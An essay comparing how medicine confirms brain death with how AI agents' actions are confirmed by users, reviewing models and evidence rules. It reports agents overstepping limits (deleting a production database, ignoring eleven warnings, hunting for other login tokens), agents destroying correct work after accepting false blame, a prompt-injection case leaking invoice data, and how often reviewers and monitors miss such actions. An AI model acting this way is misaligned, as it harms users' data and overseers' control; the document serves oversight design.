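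The apnea test then shows whether the patient tries to breathe. After giving pure oxygen for at least ten minutes, the doctor disconnects the ventilator but keeps oxygen flowing through a thin tube. Blood oxygen stays high while carbon dioxide, which normally triggers breathing, builds up. According to Merck Manuals' *Guidelines for Determining Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria*, carbon dioxide has to reach at least 60 mm Hg and rise at least 20 mm Hg above the patient's baseline without the patient taking a breath. This usually takes eight to ten minutes. If the patient takes even one breath, the doctor ends the test because the patient is not brain dead.

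This examination can be wrong for several reasons. Some brain function may be about to return, or the examiner may skip a step or misread a response. The patient may also have a condition that masks brain function. Doctors call such a condition a confounder if it interferes with part of the examination, and a mimic if it can produce every sign of brain death by itself. Whether a second examination catches the error depends on who does it and when.

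| Cause of the wrong answer | Same doctor, hours later | Different doctor, at once | Most direct check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function is about to return | Finds it if it has returned by then | Misses it | A longer wait before the first examination |
| Skipped step or misread response | May make the same error again | Has a fair chance of finding it | A checklist, or a colleague watching |
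| Sedative or low body temperature | Finds it only if the effect has worn off | Finds it only by checking the records | Drug level and temperature |
| Disease that abolishes every reflex | Can miss it for days | Finds it only by asking what injured the brain | Brain scan or recording of brain activity |

A different doctor who returns hours later has the advantages of both middle columns, at the price of the delay.

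### Who has to examine, and how often

For children, the 2023 US guideline requires two clinicians to each perform an independent examination, at least 12 hours apart, with an apnea test after each one. For adults, one examination and one apnea test are enough, though a second clinician "may" examine the patient independently (Guideline Central).

That "may" is the only one of 85 recommendations with the lowest grade, Level C, according to MDedge's *New guidelines for determining brain death released*. There was little good evidence, so a panel of 20 experts voted anonymously in three rounds, and the grades reflect how far they agreed rather than how strong the evidence was. Level C therefore means that the panel would not insist on a second examination for adults, not that a trial had found it useless. The "must" for children rests on the same kind of vote, and the panel set the 12 hours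 with the observation periods of two earlier guidelines in mind.

Examiners need training and hospital credentials but do not have to be neurologists. Advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, may examine patients independently where local law allows. A qualified clinician must directly supervise a trainee and should stay at the bedside throughout.

Other countries have different rules. In the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand, two doctors perform two examinations with no fixed interval between them, according to *Diagnosis of brain death in Brazil*. Germany requires doctors to confirm that the loss of brain function is irreversible, either by repeating the examination after an observation period or by a further test, such as a scan of blood flow to the brain (*Automated screening for clinically ascertained loss of cerebral functions*). Türkiye requires two physicians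 to agree, one a neurologist or neurosurgeon and the other a specialist in anaesthesiology or intensive care (*Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination*).

The British approach gives doctors a second opinion without a compulsory delay, but it can't detect function that returns the next day. *Brain death*, a clinical overview, similarly advises against a waiting period between two examinations and recommends only one apnea test for adults. One medical reason to limit apnea tests is that rising carbon dioxide can increase the pressure inside an injured skull. Some critics believe the test can kill brain tissue that might have survived.

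### The New York study

The best-known evidence against repeating the examination comes from New York, where a state panel had recommended two examinations six hours apart. *Second brain death examination may negatively affect organ donation* (Lustbader and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 1,229 adults and 82 children whom doctors at 100 hospitals had pronounced brain dead between June 2007 and December 2009. No patient had regained any brainstem function by the second examination.

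The average gap between the two examinations was 19.2 hours, about three times the recommended six. Doctors performed 26% fewer examinations at weekends, and the gap was longer in hospitals with 750 beds or fewer (19.9 hours) than in larger ones (16.0). These patterns suggest that much of the wait came from staffing and had no medical purpose.

166 patients, about one in eight, had a cardiac arrest either between the examinations or after the second. The study combines the two groups, so a single examination might not have prevented all of these arrests. Consent to organ donation fell from 57% to 45% as the gap between examinations lengthened, and refusals rose from 23% to 36%. The delay may have changed some families' minds, but doctors may also have postponed the second examination when a family was struggling to accept the result of the first.

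Evidence from Brazil is mixed. *Influence of the duration of brain death protocol* studied 384 potential donors and found cardiac arrests in 35.4% of cases when the process took more than 30 hours, compared with 24.6% when it was shorter. However, *Analysis of brain death declaration process and its impact on organ donation* found that, at one trauma centre, the gap did not differ between patients who became donors and those who didn't.

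If we accept the data on all 1,311 New York patients as reported, the rule of three puts the chance of recovery between examinations below about 0.23%, or one in 440. But the sample included only patients whom doctors had pronounced brain dead, which is a serious weakness for this purpose. Where hospitals required two examinations, a patient who coughed during the second would normally not have been pronounced dead, and so might never have entered the sample.

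Declarations of brain death are sometimes reversed. *Verification of Death by Neurologic Criteria* (Sarhadi, Hendershot and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 57 US organ procurement organizations, of which 12 completed the survey. Ten of the 12 had received referrals for patients whose declaration of brain death was later reversed, and all 12 had at some point doubted a declaration and asked the hospital for further assessment. This strongly suggests that first declarations are sometimes wrong, but the survey doesn't measure how often, and organizations with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply.

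Guidelines came to accept a single examination anyway. The national guideline of 2010 had already called one examination sufficient for adults. According to New York City Health and Hospitals Corporation's *Corporate Brain Death Policy*, New York State began accepting a single examination in November 2011 if enough time had passed since the injury to exclude recovery. New Jersey dropped its second assessment in 2014. *NJ Brain Death Guidelines* (2014) cites as reasons the national standard, the distress of waiting families and the risk of cardiac arrest.

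### Patients who had already passed two examinations

*The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions* lists seven published cases in which at least one brainstem function returned after a diagnosis of brain death. In four of them, the patient had met the criteria twice.

| Age | When the patient met the criteria | What returned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | Day 4, and again 24 hours later | Sucking 4 hours after the second examination, then eye opening and other responses |
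| 3 months | Day 4, and again 24 hours later | Regular breathing 8 minutes after removal of the breathing tube |
| 3 months | Days 3 and 5 | Breathing on day 43 |
| 55 years | Hours 72 and 78 | Cough, eye reflex and breathing at hour 98, in the operating room |
| 2 years | Hour 72, with a scan because the apnea test had to stop early | Breathing after removal of the breathing tube |
| 26 years | Hour 7 | Breathing at hour 28, in the operating room |
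| 59 years | Hour 51, with a scan and no apnea test | Cough and occasional breaths the next morning |

None of the seven entries reports a return of consciousness, and two of the infants are known to have died within weeks. But function did return, so the declarations were wrong under a law that requires the irreversible loss of all brain functions.

In the first four cases, a second examination failed to catch the mistake. The three infants' examinations were at least 12 hours apart, as the guideline now requires. For the 55-year-old, the timing of the first examination mattered more than the repeat. After a cardiac arrest, doctors had kept the patient below 35°C until hour 55. The current guideline recommends waiting at least 24 hours after rewarming, so neither examination should have begun before hour 79. Even that wait might not have been long enough, because the reflexes came back at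 an unknown time between hours 78 and 98.

The last two cases in the table seem to give more support for repeating the examination. The examination at hour 7 came very early, and the 59-year-old showed signs of brain function by the next morning. A later examination could have caught both errors, although the younger patient's would have had to take place before surgery.

Doctors disagree about what these cases prove. The American Academy of Neurology, which led the work on the guideline, has attributed such cases to inaccurate diagnosis. But according to the paper that collects them, which argues that brain death isn't biological death, the tests were compatible with current guidelines. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* (Fitzsimmons, Drabiak and Shetty, 2025) reports that in 2023 the academy acknowledged two false positives. Yet *Curriculum Innovation*, a paper on training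 doctors, states that no misdiagnosis is known where doctors followed the guideline.

The two positions differ less than they seem to, because doctors can treat almost any reversal as evidence that someone didn't follow the guideline. Patients need protection from both flawed guidelines and examiners' mistakes. Few reversals can be discovered, because life support usually ends soon after the declaration.

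### Zack Dunlap

One mistaken declaration of death was discovered because a relative did his own test. In November 2007, Zack Dunlap, aged 21, suffered a severe head injury in an all-terrain vehicle accident. Nguyen and Zainer (2025), in *Incoherence in the Brain Death Guideline Regarding Brain Blood Flow Testing*, reconstructed the case from 790 pages of medical records.

About 39 hours after the accident, a radiologist reported that a scan showed no blood flow to the brain. A neurological examination then found no responses, but it was incomplete. Doctors skipped the ice-water test because fluid was leaking from his ear, and the apnea test because his heart was beating too slowly. They relied on the scan instead and declared him dead. His parents agreed to donate his organs.

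Four hours later a visiting cousin, a nurse, scraped the sole of Dunlap's foot with a closed pocket knife, and Dunlap pulled the foot away. He also moved his arm across his body when the cousin dug a fingernail under one of his nails. A doctor found an eye reflex minutes later, and the hospital cancelled the preparations for surgery. Dunlap went home 48 days after the declaration and later held a steady job and raised a family.

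A formal second examination after New York's six-hour interval would have taken place at about hour 45, when Dunlap had been responding for nearly two hours. It would very probably have caught the error, if surgeons had not already begun operating. An immediate second opinion would have been less certain to catch it. Dunlap later recalled hearing a doctor say he was brain-dead, which suggests he was conscious but unable to respond at the time. This is weak evidence, because the recollection comes from a television interview four months later.

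A second reading of the scan might not have helped either. In 2023 Nguyen sent the images to three specialists without telling them the outcome. Two saw faint blood flow, but the third saw none in the cerebrum, the largest part of the brain.

The records did contain a warning, because they showed that Dunlap had been receiving the sedative propofol until less than an hour before the examination. Nguyen and Zainer doubt that propofol caused the error, because he later showed reflexes on the same dose. But the current guideline forbids doctors from using a scan to compensate for high sedative levels. A second clinician who read the medication chart would have had grounds to stop the process without examining the patient.

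### Conditions that fool every examiner

In severe Guillain-Barré syndrome, the immune system attacks the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. The brain may work normally, but it can no longer move the eyes, the throat or the breathing muscles, so the patient can look brain dead to an examiner.

*A Case of Acute Motor Axonal Neuropathy Mimicking Brain Death* (Ravikumar, Poysophon and colleagues, 2016) describes a 60-year-old man who had lost all his reflexes by his fifth day in a community hospital. His doctor thought he might meet the criteria for brain death, and staff told the family he would most likely not survive. The next day he was moved to a specialist unit, where a new team examined him and also found no reflexes, no response to pain and no attempt to breathe.

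The new team caught the mistake by checking the patient's history and running other tests, not by repeating the examination. They noticed that he had no history of a catastrophic brain injury and that his brain scan showed none, so they recorded his brain's electrical activity for 24 hours and found it normal. Ultrasound showed normal blood flow. Repeating the examination after 12 or 24 hours would have given the same wrong answer, because his reflexes and movements were absent for seven days. An apnea test would probably have been misleading too, because his breathing muscles were paralysed. Six months later he could sit in a chair and mouth words. *Lessons from a Severe Case of Fulminant Guillain–Barré Syndrome* (Saunders, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in a 38-year-old man, who improved substantially over nine months.

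Cold can have the same effect. *Neonatal and Pediatric Organ Donation* mentions early reports of children who appeared brain dead on examination after drowning accidents in cold water, and then regained normal neurological function. More doctors could have examined such a child and made the same mistake if the child was still cold.

Doctors diagnosed Jahi McMath as brain dead in 2013, but the neurologist Alan Shewmon believes she later regained minimal consciousness (*When does life end?*). He relies on videos from her family and one movement he saw himself, evidence that many doctors consider inadequate. A brain scan more than nine months after the diagnosis is stronger evidence that something unusual had happened, because it showed that much of the brain's structure had survived. Shewmon thinks blood flow was too low for the brain to work or for a scan to detect, but high enough to keep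 tissue alive. If he is right, a second examiner using the same tests would have reached the same conclusion as the first.

### What hospitals asked for instead

*Variability of Brain Death Policies in the United States* (Greer, Wang and colleagues, 2015) analysed 492 hospital policies. The national standard at the time required one examination for adults. Only 64 policies (13%) did the same, while 324 required two and 103 required more than two, in some cases five. Just over half of the policies required different physicians to perform the two examinations, which means many others allowed doctors to check their own work.

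Policies were less strict about the checks that expose confounders and mimics. Of the 492 policies, 84 (about one in six) did not require doctors to establish what had caused the brain to fail. Only 56% required them to exclude low blood pressure. Nearly all mentioned drugs, but only a quarter referred to specific drug levels. More hospitals required a repeat examination that was unnecessary under the standard than required the check that caught the Guillain-Barré case. Greer's team collected the policies between 2012 and 2014, so hospitals may have changed them since, especially after the 2023 guideline.

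Written policies are also a poor guide to what doctors do at the bedside. Fitzsimmons and colleagues review two studies. In a simulation, only 39% of trainees in neurology and critical care considered possible confounders, and 44% noticed when the mannequin breathed during the apnea test. In a survey of doctors at academic medical centres, 25% reported examining patients as the guideline describes, and 10% did not complete the apnea test.

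A competent second clinician is most likely to catch these errors, so the studies support using an independent examiner more than a long wait between examinations. The second examination protects less if both clinicians tend to miss the same things, as they may if their hospital trained them both badly.

### When a repeat adds information

Repeating a test under unchanged conditions has done little to catch mistaken declarations. In *Suitability of electroencephalography in brain death determination*, doctors recorded the brain's electrical activity twice, six hours apart, in 428 cases, and activity never reappeared. *Is a Second Transcranial Doppler Study Needed to Confirm Neurocirculatory Arrest?* found that when one ultrasound scan showed that blood flow to the brain had stopped, the next scan showed the same. If an adult has a known brain injury severe enough to cause brain death, doctors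 have waited long enough before the examination, and no confounders remain, a compulsory repeat hours later probably does little except delay the declaration.

A later examination is more useful when the first was early or incomplete, as it was for Dunlap. Even then, it would often be better to postpone the declaration until doctors can do the missing test or the drug has cleared. The published failures in children show that a declaration can be mistaken even after two examinations, but not how many other mistakes the second one caught.

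An independent clinician can catch a mistake without a long wait by checking the reasons for the diagnosis. *The diagnosis of brain death* describes a New York rule under which two physicians must certify the death of an organ donor. Both should generally observe the patient, review the medical record and decide whether they need more information, but neither has to repeat every reflex test. In the Guillain-Barré case, such a review would have shown on the first day that there was no brain injury, while reflex tests would have misled examiners for a week.

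## Who can confirm an agent's action, and how well?

In the Guillain-Barré case, the specialists caught the mistake by looking for a brain injury instead of relying on reflex tests. An agent's action likewise needs a confirmer that has, or can get, the information needed to catch any mistake the agent made. The confirmer can be the user, a second language model, or a rule requiring the agent to produce evidence before it acts.

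### Users approve nearly everything

Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, or 97%, according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless and a careful reviewer would have approved them too, so neither figure proves that anybody was careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with.

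Anthropic tested how often people catch a bad action by showing one to 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the request.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is approval fatigue, the decline in people's attention when a system asks for their approval too often. Differences between testers with long and short sessions could explain some of the drop, but the drop is large.

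Anthropic was making a case for replacing these requests, and the testers had none of their own data at stake, so a developer guarding a real database might do better. But a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), gives little reason to expect this. Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported doing so more often than the others for six of seven action types. Developers who had heard of incidents with agents also had about 2.8 times the odds of approving without close review, even after adjustment for how much they used agents. Hearing about incidents evidently doesn't make developers careful, though it probably isn't the reason they approve actions without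 close review.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had written. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The changes they reviewed had not become smaller, and approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period. Reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was good, and the study can't rule this out because it counted approvals, not missed errors.

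The distinction matters for software that learns from past approvals which actions to allow without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that a long run of approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline. Software that treats those approvals as a preference would remove the remaining confirmation prompts for users who have stopped reading them.

Many users turn off confirmation requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission requests or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with requests turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files partly to weaknesses in user review. In 80 of those 105, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. Some users would otherwise have had to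 answer hundreds of requests in a session.

The earlier formula for a check that raises no objection shows how much such approvals lower the risk that an action is wrong. If one action in a hundred is wrong, approval by a reviewer who catches 13.6% of wrong actions lowers that risk from 1% to about 0.87%. If the reviewer caught 89%, approval would lower it to about 0.11%.

### What a useful request shows

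Some requests don't give even an attentive reader enough information to judge them. In 31 of the 290 file-damage reports, the request showed a command but not its effects. A line such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much better people decide when they can see the consequences. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

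Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four versions of the approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact file, recipient and other inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
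| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last version quoted the user's original restriction and took the file and recipient from recorded events instead of the agent's description. It also stated the combined effect plainly: the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. Reviewers could open the events behind that statement.

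Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from arranging them could be due to chance, since the adjusted estimate ranges from about 20 points fewer bad approvals to 4 points more. For violations that depended on several earlier steps, the log and the arranged version each led to 7 bad approvals out of 30. Even with the best screen, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the forbidden actions, and half the requests they saw were forbidden. A developer who sees one every few months will probably be less alert.

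For a deletion, the same approach calls for three facts: the exact target, what will be lost, and what can be recovered. At PocketOS, a useful request would have stated that the volume held the live production database, that deleting the volume would also delete the backups stored on it, and that the newest other copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

The agent should not write this text. In the Railway case, the agent believed it was deleting something in staging, so its description would have repeated the error to the person meant to catch it. Railway's platform could have supplied the first two facts from its own records. The approval should cover only the action on the screen, so that any later change to the target triggers a new request. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether an action is recoverable and adding stronger warnings when it isn't. Hossain's experiment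 studied disclosure and did not test a line about recovery, so we can only guess how much that line would help.

A longer explanation can make matters worse. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft prototype that asks for approval of irreversible actions. In the first, participants had the agent work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent estimated a youth price it couldn't find, and only three of those participants noticed.

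In the second study, people judged finished answers using different summaries. They identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks differed between the two. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable. The third study tested a new interface built on the checklist. Participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate overall, and those who missed an error were more confident than before.

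The groups were small, and the tasks were questions with correct answers rather than irreversible actions. Still, the results favour a confirmation request that states an assumption the reader can check ("this volume is used only by staging") over one that recounts how the agent reached its conclusion.

A company can test how attentive its own reviewers are. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests giving them proposals that contain an important error and blocking those proposals before they take effect, much as Anthropic did with its testers. By the rule of three, a reviewer who catches all of 30 planted errors could still be missing up to 10% of errors, so passing a handful of tests is weak evidence of attentiveness.

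### A second model as the reviewer

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by giving most approvals to a second model. In Claude Code's auto mode, read-only tools and edits inside the project folder need no review. For everything else, the second model first makes a quick check that leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it checks again using step-by-step reasoning. A blocked agent has to find a safer route, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval.

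The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the results that tools return. When Anthropic left both in, the reviewer did worse on a test set of actions in which an agent had gone too far. Review with both removed meets the definition of independent confirmation better than the Harvard committee's consultation among colleagues on the same case did.

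On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, does not give permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic also set up the reviewer to block agents from searching for other login tokens after a failed login, which was one step in the PocketOS case.

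The reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) from the experiment with paid testers, doing much better than the testers themselves. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team customers in August 2026. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which makes sense only if they read more carefully than the testers did.

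### When two reviewers miss the same thing

Combining reviewers seems an obvious improvement, but the benefit depends on how often their mistakes coincide. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the chances that each reviewer misses a wrong action. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it with probability *m*₁*m*₂. If the mistakes have a correlation of *c*, the chance that both miss it is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *c* · √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) · *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

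The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the covariance of the two misses. The covariance of two events is their correlation times the square root of the product of their variances, and a yes-or-no event with probability *m* has variance *m*(1 − *m*).

If two reviewers each miss 10% of wrong actions and their misses are uncorrelated, 1% of wrong actions get past both. If the correlation is 0.5, that share rises to 5.5%, so each reviewer also misses more than half of the errors the other misses. If the correlation is 1, the share is 10%, and the second reviewer catches no errors that the first missed.

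Anthropic's counts let us apply the formula to a person and a model. The testers refused only six commands that the reviewing model would have allowed, so the testers and the model both missed 110 of the 1,053, or 10.4%. That implies a correlation of about 0.09, which is close to independence. Adding the person still lowers the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%, because the person misses 86% of the commands.

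Two models are usually each fairly accurate, but they tend to fail on the same cases. Researchers have measured this in several ways.

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time; random choice would give 33%. More accurate models overlapped more, even when they came from different companies.
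- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For human forecasters it cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3, though that comes from earlier work.
- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39.

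Kohli converts that correlation into an equivalent number of independent votes, which is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*) for *k* judges with average correlation *c*. Nine judges at 0.391 count as 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because people often disagree about such sentences and Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct.

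A majority vote among several models is a poor way to decide whether an action should proceed. On the Colombian questions, 15 models got 84.3% right by majority vote, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them the majority outvoted a correct answer. For an irreversible action, it is safer to hold the action if any reviewer objects, though this causes more needless stops. If two reviewers each wrongly object to 5% of good actions, independently of each other, together they hold almost 10% of good actions.

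Choosing reviewers from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge whether statements were true. Based on the models' written verdicts, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false statements on average. In some tests, up to 37% of the statements that both models accepted were false. The researchers also estimated each model's judgement from its internal activity. By one method, the correlation of errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. However, the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. By another method, it was slightly higher.

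This follows from the formula. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving each reviewer's miss rate reduces joint misses to 2.0%. A company choosing a second model should therefore consider how many errors it catches before considering who made it.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 finished pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so here too the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model did no better than Opus in a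 fresh session.

These figures all come from exam questions, forecasts, statements and planted defects. Models' errors could be much more or less correlated when they judge whether a deletion is safe. A company can calculate the correlation for its own actions by logging two reviewers' verdicts on planted errors.

### Rules that demand evidence

A rule can also require the agent to justify an action. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, the September 2026 study of falsely accused agents, tested such rules in a setting where giving in to the accusation does real damage.

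In some of its 365 tasks, the agent took over finished work that was already correct. In the others, it did the work itself and checked it. A message or file then blamed the work for some later problem without naming a remedy. The workspace contained the reasons for the existing set-up, but the agent had no access to the facts that would show whether the work was at fault. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. To measure damage, the researchers replayed later events, such as 60 attempts to connect securely to a website, and counted how many failed.

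The 14 models damaged correct work in 12.5% to 60.1% of runs. In the website task, an infrastructure leader blamed the site's security certificate for a mismatch. GPT-5.6 Sol found that there was no replacement certificate and acknowledged that removing the existing one would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway. Asking the agent whether it had looked at the evidence would not have caught this.

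The researchers tried three interventions with two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. The first was a rule in the agent's instructions that required it to present new evidence from the workspace that others could check before it undid verified work. The second was the gate on irreversible calls mentioned earlier, which required either such evidence or a second confirmation from a user. The third applied the same gate only when the recent conversation showed signs that the agent was accepting false blame or ignoring evidence.

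| Intervention | Runs with damaged work | Runs in which the agent accepted blame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.9% | 39.4% |
| Written evidence rule | 13.2% | 17.3% |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 11.9% | 23.1% |
| Gate triggered by warning signs | 10.8% | 18.5% |

The written rule reduced damage by 69%, compared with 72% for the gate. It also led to fewer false confessions and is much easier to install. But unlike the gate, it works only if the agent follows it, and Lemkin's agent at Replit ignored eleven warnings. The third version did slightly better than either, but it relied on warning signals that the researchers had built for their own test, and a company would have to replace these with its own.

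Every accusation in the study was false, so a gate that refused all rollbacks would have scored perfectly. We can't tell from the results how often these interventions would stop an agent from repairing work that really was broken. Asking the user to confirm again is also weak protection when the user made the false accusation.

At PocketOS, a gate enforcing an evidence rule would have held the deletion, because the rule would have required proof that the volume belonged only to staging, and no such proof existed. The check does not need a language model. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested fixed rules that examine shell commands before they run. The rules caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10% of valid ones. Checks of the command's syntax and of whether the program exists caught half of the errors and raised no false alarms. However, a valid command can still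 delete the wrong database. To catch that, a program needs a record of what the target contains and what the user allowed.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that keeps such a record. It traces which data went into each file, compares a proposed action with the user's restrictions, and labels the action allowed, a violation, or, if the record is incomplete, unknown. When the monitor held both violations and unknown cases, two small models carried out forbidden actions in 6 and 7 of 120 runs, down from 52 and 58. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. When the researchers removed the comparison with the user's own restrictions, leaving only general warnings about sensitive actions, the monitor found 37.5% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%.

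The monitor is designed for a complete record, but real systems often keep patchy ones. When part of the record was missing, holding every unknown case reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 77%. The paper suggests instead sending unknown cases to a person, with a statement of which evidence is missing. The person would then get fewer requests, and more of them would depend on something only the user knows.

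## Why must those who want the outcome not make the judgement?

A reviewer with all the evidence it needs can still approve a mistake because it gains from the action. Medicine tries to prevent this by not letting anyone who wants the organs decide whether the patient is dead. The rule is old and few people dispute it. Yet in 2025 US officials reported that preparations for organ recovery had gone ahead while patients showed signs of brain function. Many of the problems arose before anyone declared death, at a stage the rule barely covered.

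### Who may declare death

Under the dead donor rule, surgeons may not remove a vital organ from a living patient, and the donation itself may not kill the donor. A healthy person can still give a kidney, because people can live with one. The rule is an ethical principle rather than a statute, though a surgeon who broke it would risk a homicide charge. It does not specify who decides that the donor is dead.

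Under the 2006 version of the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, the model law behind the states' donation statutes, neither the doctor who attends the patient at death nor the doctor who determines the time of death may take part in removing or transplanting the organs. The original 1968 version had a similar clause. The Harvard committee gave much the same advice that year, but the Act gives it legal force.

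National policy goes further for donation after circulatory death (DCD). OPTN bars any member of the hospital's team who declares death, whether or not they are a doctor, from taking any part in recovering or transplanting the organs. The surgeons who will recover the organs must not be present when the hospital withdraws life support. Neither they nor the staff of the organ procurement organization (OPO) may declare death or guide the care that keeps a dying patient comfortable.

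The restriction on comfort care matters because organ recovery has a deadline. If the patient does not die within about two hours of the withdrawal of life support, the organs are unusable and surgeons do not try to recover them, according to The Republic, an Indiana newspaper. Heavy sedation can slow a patient's breathing, so someone who needs the patient to die within two hours should not choose the dose.

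All these rules protect the declaration of death, but in DCD the earlier prognosis that leads the family to agree to withdraw life support matters at least as much. If that prognosis was wrong, the patient will have died because of a mistake, even if a doctor correctly declares the death an hour later. The clause in the Anatomical Gift Act does not address the prognosis.

### How a stake changes an honest judgement

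The formula from the beginning of this comparison shows how a stake affects even a judge who estimates the risk correctly. If *q* is the chance that the judgement is wrong, *L* the harm from a mistaken go-ahead and *D* the harm from a needless stop, holding the act is better when *q* > *D*/(*D* + *L*).

Now suppose the judge also receives a benefit *B* whenever the act goes ahead, whether or not it was right. To this judge, going ahead costs *qL* − *B* and holding costs (1 − *q*)*D*. The judge therefore holds the act only when

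*q* > (*D* + *B*)/(*D* + *L*).

If *L* is a thousand times *D*, a judge with no stake holds the act when the risk of error is above about 0.1%. If *B* is nine times *D*, the threshold rises to 1%. If the judge also feels only a tenth of the loss, because somebody else bears it, the threshold rises to 10/101, or about 9.9%. That judge would allow actions almost a hundred times as risky as the first judge would.

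Better evidence would not correct this, because the judge in the example already knows the true risk. Separating the roles would, because it removes *B*. A judge with no stake can still get *q* wrong, which is why medicine combines separation with waiting periods and second examiners. In practice, a stake may also distort the estimate of *q*, since people who hope for a result can be slow to notice evidence against it.

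A stake can also make a judge too cautious. If an institution punishes mistaken approvals but ignores needless stops, its judges will stop too many actions. A neutral judge has to bear some responsibility for both errors.

### Pressure before the declaration

Staff from the organ procurement organization (OPO) arrive at the hospital while the patient is alive. They check whether the patient is a registered donor, talk to the family, request tests and look for recipients. None of this involves declaring death, but a coordinator who spends a day or more at the bedside has many chances to influence people who are still deciding about treatment.

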